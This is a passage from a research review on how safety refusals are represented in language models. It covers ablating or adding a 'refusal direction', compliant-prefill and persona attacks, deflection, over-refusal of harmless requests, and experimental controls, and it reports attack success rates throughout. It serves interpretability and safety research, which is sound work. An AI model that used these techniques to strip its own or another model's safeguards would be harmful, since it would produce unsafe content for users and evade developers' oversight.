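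Dang and Ngo traced both failures to overlap between the refusal direction and the average harmless activation. Removing the shared part from the direction before ablating cut collapse on Gemma-2-9B from 50% to 1% and raised attack success on Llama-3.2-3B from 10.3% to 56.7%. Restoring the harmless average, as in the affine method, was at least as effective an attack as this correction, according to one of their two judges. But on three of the eight models, the share of harmless answers it rewrote was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with their correction.

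Attack success barely changed on six of the eight models, so the zero point matters more in some models than in others. The failures also don't carry over directly to Arditi and colleagues' test, which excluded directions from the final layers and changed everything the later layers computed.

### Results on 13 models

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. All of them answer without a separate reasoning stage. Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful instructions, none of which they had used to find the direction. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these instructions. Ablation lowered the refusal rate across the models and led them to write unsafe replies.

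In Llama 3 8B, refusals fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that a judge rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. At least 14% of the replies therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still rated safe. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the ablated 70B version explained that there is none.

The converse test used 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, which the models normally answer. Adding the direction made the models start refusing them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. On the selection data, the effect was weakest for Llama 3 70B, whose average log-odds of refusing were 0.13, or roughly even odds.

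More recent work has largely confirmed the basic result. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, counting a success only if the reply was also coherent. One direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests and to induce refusals of harmless ones. Using up to five directions added little.

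*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that ablation reduced refusals in OLMo-3 7B from 25% to zero. The low starting rate makes this a less demanding test than JailbreakBench was for Arditi and colleagues' models.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" leave open

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. They call it necessary because the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests when the component is removed, and sufficient because adding the vector makes the models refuse requests they would otherwise answer. Both claims describe the effects of particular interventions and are weaker than the words suggest.

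The researchers selected the direction for the same effects they later reported. They measured those effects on new instructions, where a candidate selected by luck would have done badly, so the result isn't circular. But the search could only show that at least one such direction exists, not that it is unique or that the model normally uses it. Arditi and colleagues describe the work as closer to an existence proof. Other directions can work about as well, as Wang and colleagues found with three different extraction methods.

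Researchers can check whether a direction is an accident of the data by fitting it separately on two halves of the examples and comparing the results. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studied a behaviour other than refusal, did this and got two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.82.

The selection score also looked only at the first token of the reply, so it favours directions that affect how a reply opens. The opening isn't always decisive. When Dang and Ngo applied their corrected ablation to Gemma-2-9B, the model mostly stopped opening with a refusal, but 116 of 240 replies then drifted into explaining why the request was harmful. Attack success stayed near 14%. They could find a direction associated with this later deflection, but ablating it as well made almost no difference. The component was necessary for the usual opening, and the model could still avoid answering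 without it. (This again concerns the last layer only.)

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for its function and acknowledge that it might represent something like harm or danger. This is plausible because, in the base versions of the four models they examined, which had no refusal training, harmful requests already produced activations strongly aligned with the chat model's refusal direction. If the direction represents harm, ablation may keep the model from recognizing harm while leaving its tendency to refuse harmful requests intact. The yoga reply would then make sense as the response of a model made to treat yoga as harmful. However, the reply's wording is weak evidence for this, because refusals routinely mention danger.

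Some evidence from OLMo-3 suggests instead that post-training built most of the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson computed one direction in the base model and another in the chat model, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.155. This is compatible with the base-model result, because harmful and harmless requests can separate along many directions at once. Ablation barely changed OLMo-3's score on moral judgments (0.73 against 0.75), so it probably didn't remove the model's whole representation of harm.

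Similarly, showing that adding a vector is sufficient to cause refusal doesn't show that the vector acts on refusal directly, because it may act on an earlier step. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that adding a distinct harmfulness direction to harmless instructions can also make models refuse, though less reliably than adding the refusal direction.

Finally, the direction may be necessary only for some kinds of refusal. Wang and colleagues instructed their models to refuse every request. Ablating the direction found from harmful and harmless requests had little effect on these refusals. So the direction matters for the refusals that safety training produces, but it doesn't seem to be a general mechanism for declining.

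### System prompts and stronger attacks

A low attack success rate under ablation does not prove that a model's refusal is robust, as results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, show. Arditi and colleagues tested six models on 159 of its requests, with and without the default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation). They also listed published results for GCG, an attack that searches for a separate string of tokens to append to each request. The table gives attack success rates.

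| Model | Ablation, with system prompt | Ablation, without system prompt | GCG, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | not reported |

With its refusal direction ablated, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to about 5% of requests when its system prompt was in place and 63% when it wasn't. Testing only with the system prompt would have made the model's refusal look robust.

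Llama-2 seems to be unusually responsive to system prompts in general. Arditi and colleagues tried 12 system prompts on both Llama-2 7B and Qwen 7B. Attack success averaged 30.0% on Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama-2's own system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's doesn't, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference between the models. Giving Llama-2's prompt to the ablated Qwen 7B only lowered attack success from 79.2% to 75.5%.

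The way the researchers found each direction may also contribute. The chat templates listed for the experiments contain no system prompt, so they probably found the directions without one. With a long safety prompt, refusal in Llama-2 may depend on a somewhat different direction, which this ablation would miss. Computing the direction with the system prompt present and then ablating it would test this.

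GCG also had a higher success rate than ablation on all three Llama-2 models under the same system prompt, with 34.5% against 22.6% on the 7B version. Ablation therefore doesn't test the worst case, and a model that still refuses after it may comply under an attack that doesn't edit activations directly.

### Controls

Removing part of a model's activations could reduce refusals simply by disrupting the model. The usual check is to repeat the intervention with a random direction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) removed up to ten random directions from Qwen 3 8B and 14B, and the models' refusal rates didn't change. But in the 1.7B version, removing more random directions raised attack success from 22% to 45%. Ablating the single difference-in-means direction raised it to 80%, so part of that direction's effect in the small model may have come from general disruption.

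A random direction is a rather weak control for ablation. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for about 1/64 of a vector's length, so removing it changes the vector very little. A refusal direction chosen for its effects may account for far more. A fairer control would change the activations by the same amount as removing the refusal direction does.

Two studies have used random vectors as controls for activation addition. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared each steering vector with 20 random vectors of the same length, and with random vectors scaled to change the next-token probabilities by about as much. Neither kind of random vector had much effect on the behaviours studied. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) applied both controls to refusal in eight models. Random directions of equal size raised or lowered the refusal rate by at most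 2 percentage points, whereas adding the model's own direction raised it by 4 to 39 points. Random directions had to be 1.7 to 4.7 times as large to change next-token probabilities on benign text by the same amount, and even then the model's own direction had the larger effect on refusal in every model.

A single random direction isn't enough as a control, because some random directions affect behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of steering stories, a random direction shifted the outcome by 7 to 8 points at high strength. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested how well models distinguish prefilled replies from their own, using ten random directions and reporting the full range of their effects. In four models the refusal direction had a larger effect than any of the ten, but in Qwen3-14B a random direction had about as large an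 effect.

Removing random directions as a control also can't show whether removing any meaningful direction would have had the same effect. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which studied refusals on politically sensitive topics, therefore included directions for sentiment and formality among its controls.

Evaluations need to measure coherence separately, so that garbled replies don't count as successful attacks. Models used to judge harmfulness don't necessarily filter these replies out. Dang and Ngo gave the collapsed replies from Gemma-2-9B to two widely used judges. The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% of them harmful, while Llama Guard 3 labelled 98.3% harmful. Dang and Ngo recommend reporting the collapse rate and counting only fluent replies as successful attacks.

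To check for subtler damage, Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on all 13 models. Excluding TruthfulQA, scores fell by less than one percentage point on average. The largest drop was 6.3 points, for Qwen 7B on grade-school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in every model. In one example, a question assumed that UFOs were alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B corrected the assumption, while the ablated version speculated about why governments might hide the truth. The direction seems to affect how readily a model challenges a false premise, as well as whether it refuses requests.

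Multiple-choice scores can miss large changes in ordinary writing. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, last-layer ablation moved scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by at most 0.7 points, but substantially changed 88% of Gemma-2-2B's answers to harmless requests. A multiple-choice answer depends only on which of four letters scores highest, and the top letter can stay the same even when most of the prose changes. The changed answers weren't necessarily worse, and in most cases a judge showed no strong preference for the originals. Still, the most direct way to find out how much else ablation changes is to compare full replies to harmless requests with and without it. Arditi and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B, and many of the replies were identical.

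## Does one direction stand for the whole refusal?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm, select a refusal over an answer, and generate the wording, and these steps may depend on different activations. Ablating a direction could stop refusals by interfering with any of these steps, which makes the result harder to interpret than if refusal depended on a single direction. A model may also have more than one mechanism that can produce a refusal, in which case refusals could survive the removal of any single direction.

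### Recognizing harm and declining

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues compared activations in Llama-2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the assistant header.

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a difference between these groups could reflect either harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the models' mistakes, meaning harmful requests they answered and harmless ones they refused. For each activation $h$ they computed

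$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for a group the model handled correctly. A positive score means that the activation looks more like that of a refused harmful request.

At the last instruction token, the score mostly tracked whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests scored positive on average even when the model went on to answer them. At the end of the header, the score instead tracked whether the model would refuse, though in Llama-2 this was true only in the later layers.

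The header also affects behaviour. When the researchers left it out, refusals of harmful AdvBench requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B. Some of this drop may have nothing to do with refusal, because a count of refusal phrases would record a continuation of the user's message as a non-refusal. The models still refused most of the requests without the header, so it can't be the only place where refusals form.

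Reblitz-Richardson found that the activations of four models varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions at the control token in the header where the template ends and the answer begins. At ordinary text positions in three of those models, the figure was above 33. The lower dimensionality at the header may help explain why removing one direction has such a large effect.

### The reply inversion task

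Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the header. Adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, they used a *reply inversion task*. They appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so that the word for "harmful" was the opposite of a refusal.

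Qwen2 7B normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction increasingly changed this answer to "Certainly", as we would expect if the model now judged the request harmful. Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The other models gave similar results.

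The evidence for the harmfulness direction is strong, because adding it pushed the model towards an affirmative word even though the same vector can cause refusals elsewhere. The evidence for the refusal direction is weaker because "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal. Adding that direction could have increased the model's estimate of harm while also promoting "No" strongly enough to hide the change. The direction does seem to act on the answer words, since subtracting it on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly". Using answer words unrelated to refusing, such as "A" and "B", would remove the ambiguity.

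Models can also keep recognizing harm when they lose refusal in other ways. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores at the last instruction token barely changed. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) disabled the attention heads it had linked to refusal and then amplified a harm-recognition vector by a factor of up to 20, but this did not restore refusals.

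*SafeDepth* (2026) similarly reports that a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from benign prompts well (AUC 0.946), yet skipping a single later layer could turn a refusal into compliance. Another 170 refusals stayed the same when layers were skipped, so this was not a general effect of skipping layers.

### How recognition might become refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, asked which parts of the network connect the two steps. They compared 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. To measure recognition, they trained probes on the vectors that each attention step and each MLP step adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they passed intermediate activations through the model's output layer and computed

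$$E(h) = \log \sum_{v \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_v(h)} - \log \sum_{v \in \text{compliance}} e^{z_v(h)},$$

where $z_v(h)$ is the score of token $v$ and the sums run over words typical of refusing and of complying. The change in $E$ across a step shows how much refusal evidence the step writes. If an MLP step raised $E$ by 3 on harmful requests and by 1 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing would be 2.

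Harm was easier to read from the attention steps than from the MLP steps in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, the MLP steps wrote more harm-selective refusal evidence than the attention steps did. Post-training increased how much of this evidence the MLP steps wrote in every base-chat pair, but it did not systematically make harm easier to detect. It also concentrated the writing in the last quarter of the layers, which accounted for a median of 64% of the positive MLP writing, up from 23% in the base models.

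Interventions support the proposed order. Changing early attention steps shifted the final refusal score. Resetting the later MLP steps to their original values removed much of that shift, and resetting later attention steps removed less of it.

However, $E$ measures support for particular words, and the last layers of any language model turn internal states into words. Writing in the late layers could therefore reflect the phrasing of a refusal that earlier layers had already determined. Weng and colleagues showed that chat models favour refusal words over matched control vocabularies, which rules out a general increase in writing but doesn't separate deciding to refuse from phrasing the refusal. Arditi and colleagues' ablation doesn't separate them either, because it acts after both the attention and MLP steps in every layer.

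### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities or that assume they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including six related to safety or policy and one for wrongly refused harmless requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal.

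Adding any of the directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and benign requests together. The final refusal rates are weak evidence for this similarity because most were near 100% for both groups, which left little room for the directions to differ. The replies did differ in style, with some directions producing warnings about harm and others producing reminders that the model isn't human or short statements of confusion.

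Ablation gave a more informative result. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for requests that the models declined for other reasons. Joad and colleagues then computed one direction from examples of all 11 kinds and tested every direction on a common pool of refused requests:

| Model | Best direction from one kind of refusal | Direction from the mixed examples |
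|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.1% | 81.1% |

The figures are the shares of refusals that ablation turned into non-refusals. The mixed direction is still a single direction, so the result partly supports Arditi and colleagues. Many kinds of refusal share a component, and removing it suppresses most of them.

A calculation shows why a mixed direction can work so much better. Suppose the 11 directions have equal length and every pair has a cosine of 0.5. Each then has a cosine of about 0.74 with their average. If an activation lies along the average, ablating any one of the 11 directions leaves $1 - 0.74^2$, or about 45%, of its squared length, while ablating the average removes all of it. Ablating a direction computed from one kind of refusal may therefore leave nearly half of the shared component by this measure.

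These numbers shouldn't be taken as an upper limit on how many refusals a safety direction can change. On the common pool, the safety direction changed only 14.1% of refusals in Llama 3 8B, whereas Arditi and colleagues' direction had removed nearly all of that model's refusals of harmful requests. In Gemma it changed 1.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the near-elimination of safety refusals in the same study. The results evidently depend heavily on the choice of requests and on how the direction is selected.

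Joad and colleagues also decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Different kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, and each also had its own, often connected with a topic or style. This fits the ablation result. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for wrongful refusals need more dimensions than those for refusals of harmful requests to account for 80% of the variance, so wrongful refusals may be harder to capture with one direction. But variance alone doesn't show which of those dimensions cause the refusals.

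### Cones of directions

Even for harmful requests alone, many directions may work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by optimization instead of averaging activations. They started with a random vector and adjusted it so that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, while ablating it produced harmful answers and changed harmless ones as little as possible.

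They then extended the search to a *cone*, a set of directions that combine several basis vectors with no negative weights:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0.$$

If $b_1$ and $b_2$ both control refusal, a mixture such as $0.6\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$ should too. A cone includes only mixtures without negative weights, because a negative weight could make one part of the mixture oppose the other. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the directions worked poorly in cones with more dimensions.

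Being at right angles doesn't make the basis vectors separate mechanisms, because ablating one direction in early layers can change later layers' output along another. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this between orthogonal refusal directions, so they introduced a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

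Several refusal directions came close to meeting this test and still worked better as attacks than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together raised the attack success rate, which exceeded that of ablating the ordinary difference-in-means direction once four were included. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is good evidence that the model can arrive at a refusal in more than one way.

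The model may not use these independent directions in normal operation, because an optimizer can find directions that affect behaviour only when someone intervenes on them. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by training text suffixes that reduced the model's activation along one of the directions, and the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time with these suffixes. But the training also rewarded compliant openings, so the direction may not account for all of that success. The search for directions may also favour familiar mechanisms, because the researchers generated its target replies by ablating or adding the usual refusal direction.

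Training data may determine how far one direction suffices. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that repetitive refusals concentrate the changes that training makes to activations. The argument uses *stable rank*, a measure of how many directions a matrix is spread over. For a matrix of the first tokens in $N$ refusals, it is

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

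where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. If 96% of refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is about 1.04. With four equally common first tokens it is 4. In OLMo-2 1B, fine-tuning on more varied openings went with a higher stable rank in the activations and made single-direction ablation less effective. This is a case study of one small model, but it suggests that the repeated openings behind shallow alignment also make refusal easier to ablate.

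### Suppressing refusal through a persona

Refusals can also disappear without direct edits to the refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a "compliant persona" direction by comparing activations when the model was told to answer fully with activations when it was told to evade or refuse. Adding this direction at layer 20 cut the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

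Llama did not give harmful answers to most of the requests it stopped refusing. Under the persona, 42.2% of its replies counted as harmful, and 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, usually because they were incoherent or off-topic.

Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal in Llama by adding the refusal direction. The refusal rate was only 2.6% when they added it at layer 14, but 65.5% when they added it at layers 22 and 24 together. They conclude that the model still computes refusal under the persona, but that late layers keep the model from expressing it.

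The failure at layer 14 only weakly supports this conclusion. Llama Guard 3 rated 98.1% of the replies unsafe, but a separate judge found almost no harmful information in them. The replies look like the collapsed Gemma text that Llama Guard 3 mislabelled in Dang and Ngo's experiments. If adding the direction this early broke the model's output, the failure is little evidence of where the persona acts.

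Removing the persona direction gives better evidence. Removal at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8%, but this only undid the addition made at the same layer. Removal at layer 22, after two more layers had processed the altered activations, still restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. Removal at layer 24 restored refusal to only 49.8%. Much of the damage therefore happened between layers 22 and 24, at least when the persona direction is added at layer 20. Adding it earlier would show whether the late layers are special or simply come after the intervention.

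The persona direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama, so it doesn't suppress refusal just by cancelling that direction. But the instructions used to find it contrasted refusing with answering fully, so it may represent willingness to answer more than a persona in the usual sense.

### When refusal turns into deflection

In Dang and Ngo's experiments, the ablated Gemma-2-9B often stopped opening with a refusal but still didn't help. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied this in the same model with harmful requests and with questions about the model's own hidden instructions. For each type, they switched off the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most associated with it at layer 20. A judge then sorted 20 replies of each type:

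| Request and condition | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unmodified | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, features removed | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Hidden instructions, unmodified | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Hidden instructions, features removed | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Three of the five refusals lost on questions about hidden instructions became deflections, while five of the six lost on harmful requests became neither refusals nor deflections. At this layer, deflections therefore replaced refusals mainly on questions about hidden instructions, though removing the features for harmful requests at layer 31 also turned three of five lost refusals into deflections. Each condition had 20 replies, so a single reply changes a figure by 5 percentage points.

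The choice of measure mattered more than these differences. On the questions about hidden instructions, refusals fell from 100% to 35% according to a phrase-based classifier, but by the judge's ratings the model still refused or deflected 90% of the time. Most of the drop in the classifier's count came from a change in wording.

In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while the model responded to ten questions about its hidden instructions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it now talked about harm instead of describing itself as a language model. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size.

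### Telling the cases apart

Refusal rates alone can't show which of these ablation has changed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of prompts in encoded text, makes the same point about attacks. A model might stop refusing because its representation of harm has degraded, which would call for more or better safety data. Or later computation might no longer use that representation, which would call for repairing the link between them. The study used a probe to try to distinguish these two causes, but the result was withdrawn.

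The most useful additional measurement is to ask the ablated model whether the request is harmful, as in the reply inversion task but with neutral answer words. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) already uses the inversion task in this way, to tell whether attention heads affect the judgment of harm or the refusal that follows it. A tester also needs a judge that separates refusals, deflections, useful answers and garbled text. Together the two measurements distinguish most cases:

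| Reply after ablation | Model's judgment of the request | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Useful answer | Harmless | The model no longer recognizes the harm |
| Useful answer | Harmful | The model recognizes the harm but no longer acts on it |
| Deflection | Harmful | The wording changed, and the model still declines |
| Refusal | Harmful | Refusal has a second route, or the ablation missed part of the first |

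The judgment is only meaningful if the ablated model still calls harmless requests harmless, so the tester has to ask about those too.

A probe is a substitute that takes fewer resources, but its results need careful interpretation. If the probe relies on the ablated direction, ablation will lower its score regardless of what else the model still represents. Training a new probe on the ablated activations avoids this problem. However, if the new probe succeeds, that shows only that the activations still contain information about harm, which the model may not be using.

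Weng and colleagues combined a recognition score with a refusal-writing score, both available before the model starts its reply. Some jailbreaks had low scores on both, while others had a fairly high recognition score but a reduced refusal-writing score. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused had higher recognition scores than those it answered. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-2 internally placed wrongly refused harmless requests on the harmless side. These findings can both be true if such requests look more harmful than ordinary ones but still fall on the harmless side.

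When a refusal survives ablation, the tester can compute a new direction from the surviving refusals and ablate it alone and together with the original. If ablating both directions removes the refusals but ablating either one alone does not, the model probably has two routes that can each produce the refusal. If ablating the new direction alone is enough, the original was probably a poor estimate of a shared component. In Joad and colleagues' study, a single mixed direction suppressed most of the refusals that survived ablation of the safety direction, which supports the second explanation for many of them.

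## What do the two tests show when they are combined?

Researchers can combine the two tests to find where in the reply a forced opening takes effect. They prefill a compliant opening, edit the activations at chosen tokens, and check whether the model goes back to refusing. Kwon reported the most detailed experiments of this kind in July 2026.

The study is limited because it is a preprint by one independent researcher, its main models have only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and almost all of its harmful requests come from AdvBench. Most of the interventions use Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Kwon repeated several of them on Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. The study's best feature is its controls. Kwon lists every control, and about a third of the results did not pass them in their original form.

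With a prefill of "Sure, here is", Qwen2.5-1.5B refused only 3% of harmful requests, although a probe on the prompt still detected harm. The same prefill was less effective on two larger models, cutting refusals from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. Kwon investigates why a strong harm signal over the prompt doesn't lead to a refusal.

### Putting the harm signal back

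Kwon first replaced the activation at the start of the attacked reply with the average end-of-prompt activation for harmful requests. The refusal rate returned to between 97% and 100%, depending on the layer, which appears to prove that the model had stopped refusing because the original activation lacked information about harm.

The control patched in the average activation for harmless requests instead, and refusals returned just as often. That activation doesn't represent a harmful request, so the representation of harm in the original patch can't explain the effect. Kwon calls the effect generic disruption, meaning that the patch interrupts the compliant sentence and the model reverts to refusing.

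Both patches came from the end of the prompt, where a reply normally begins, and the model could still read the harmful request through attention. The patches may therefore have acted like the inserted assistant header in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, returning the model to the point where it learned to refuse. Patching in a random vector of the same size would help to distinguish such a reset from mere damage. Under either explanation, the result doesn't show whether the harm signal had gone missing.

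Kwon got clearer evidence from a narrower intervention, which added only the probe's harm direction, at layer 12, to the activations over the reply. This restored refusal to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same size. The random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so at least one restored more refusal than the harm direction. With a harm direction computed from separate requests, the figures were 42% and 13%. The harm signal seems to help cause refusal, but part of the raw effect comes from disturbing the activations.

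The results also depended on which tokens Kwon edited. When Kwon added the direction only over the reply, the model refused 12% of harmless requests. Adding it everywhere, including over the prompt, restored slightly more refusals of harmful requests (58%) but raised refusals of harmless ones to 40%, probably because the edit made harmless prompts look harmful.

Kwon then varied the position and strength of the edit within a window of 22 tokens, made up of the prefill and the next 18 tokens:

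| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Strength per token | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 3% |
| Whole window | 1 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| Whole window | 0.5 | 0% |
| Every other token | 1 | 1% |
| Every other token | 2 | 48% |

Editing only the first half of the window worked as well as editing all of it, while editing only the second half did almost nothing, even at double strength. Editing the whole window at half strength had no effect, so the total amount added doesn't determine the result. Each token seems to need an edit of some minimum strength.

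Kwon uses "first half of the reply" to mean the prefill and about seven more tokens, roughly one short sentence. In a follow-up check, the first third of the window was enough.

Editing only the tokens the model generated restored at most 3% of refusals, while editing the prefill tokens as well restored 57% in the same check. This is consistent with how attention works. Every later token draws on the prefill's activations, so editing them affects the whole continuation, whereas editing one generated token leaves the prefill unchanged.

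A late refusal is still possible with the right intervention, despite the weak result for the second half. Inserted headers restored refusals even after 500 forced tokens, but adding this one direction late, in the middle of a compliant sentence, fails. If Kwon's scoring ended with the window, a refusal phrase also had only about 11 tokens in which to appear.

The wording of the prefill also changed the result. The same edit restored 86% of refusals after "Sure," but only 6% to 12% after a longer opening that promised a detailed guide. The 42% figure was measured with one opening at one strength, so it isn't a general measure of how much refusal can be recovered.

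### Transplanting a refusing state

Kwon's next vector came from the model's own refusals. For 260 harmful requests, Kwon recorded the average activation over the first generated tokens, once without a prefill, when the model refused, and once with it, when the model complied. The difference is

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{refusing}} - \bar{h}_{\text{complying}}.$$

Kwon added $d$ to the early part of attacked replies to 100 other requests. Refusals returned in 74% of cases, and in only slightly more, 78%, when the edit covered the whole window. Adding a random vector of the same length restored no refusals. Results were similar on Phi-3-mini, where refusals returned in 69% of cases with the early edit and 2% with the random vector.

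The random control rules out simple disturbance, but it doesn't show what the vector contains. Kwon recorded one average while the model was writing an apology and the other while it was writing instructions, so the difference between them must include the words themselves. Adding the vector could just push the model towards apologizing, but then it should have produced apologies on harmless requests too. Refusals of those requests rose only from 12% to 18%, so the outcome still depended heavily on the request. A stricter control would take the vector from a model reciting a refusal after a harmless request.

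This transfer used the difference along all dimensions of the activations. Kwon also looked for a single direction that separated the refusals from the compliant responses produced under the weakened prefill described earlier. The best direction had an AUC of 0.73, while a probe using all dimensions reached about 0.85. When Kwon added one such direction during the full-strength attack, it restored at most 7% of refusals.

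Switching off attention heads didn't isolate refusal either. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 heads, and removing any single one did not stop it from refusing. Removing all attention made the model produce the same gibberish for every request. Kwon concludes that refusal is spread widely through the network and is fragile only at the start of the reply.

Kwon's results are good evidence against a single head being responsible for refusal, but much weaker evidence against the result of Arditi and colleagues, who stopped refusals in 13 models by removing one direction. Kwon's experiments with directions all add a vector to bring refusal back, and none removes a direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did. Many heads can write to the same direction, so refusal could survive the loss of any one head and still depend on that direction.

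### Cutting attention to the prefill

The prefill could keep the model answering in two ways. It might shape the answer through the first token the model generates and have no further effect, or the model might keep drawing on it as it writes. Kwon tested the second possibility by blocking attention from the generated tokens to the prefill.

An attention head gives token $j$ the weight

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

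where $s_j$ is a score for how relevant that token is at the current position. Kwon added $\ln(1-\lambda)$ to the score of every prefill token, which multiplies its $e^{s_j}$ by $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ the token drops out and the remaining weights grow until they again sum to 1. Kwon did this in every layer and head over the first nine generated tokens.

Blocking attention to any tokens might disrupt the model, and some tokens matter far more than others. The prefill received about 8% of the attention on average, while certain template tokens received much more. As a control, Kwon therefore blocked prompt tokens that had received nearly the same total attention as the prefill.

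| Attention blocked | Refusal | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| To the prefill, early tokens | 24% | 18% |
| To the prefill, later tokens | 4% | 53% |
| To the prefill, throughout | 29% | 3% |
| To matched prompt tokens, early tokens | 1% | 50% |

The contrast with the matched control is convincing, and Phi-3-mini showed it too (25% against 1%). The early tokens of the reply still depend on the prefill. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 4%.

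Harmful content fell by more than refusals rose. With attention blocked throughout, about two thirds of the replies were neither refusals nor harmful, according to the automatic scores. Blocking attention mainly stopped the harmful answer, although it is accurate to call the 24% "restored refusal".

This experiment can't show how the attack begins, because the model predicts its first free token from the activation at the last forced token, before the cut applies. If the first free token continues the compliant sentence, later tokens can continue from it. This may be why most replies still contained no refusal.

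### The same cut in a base model

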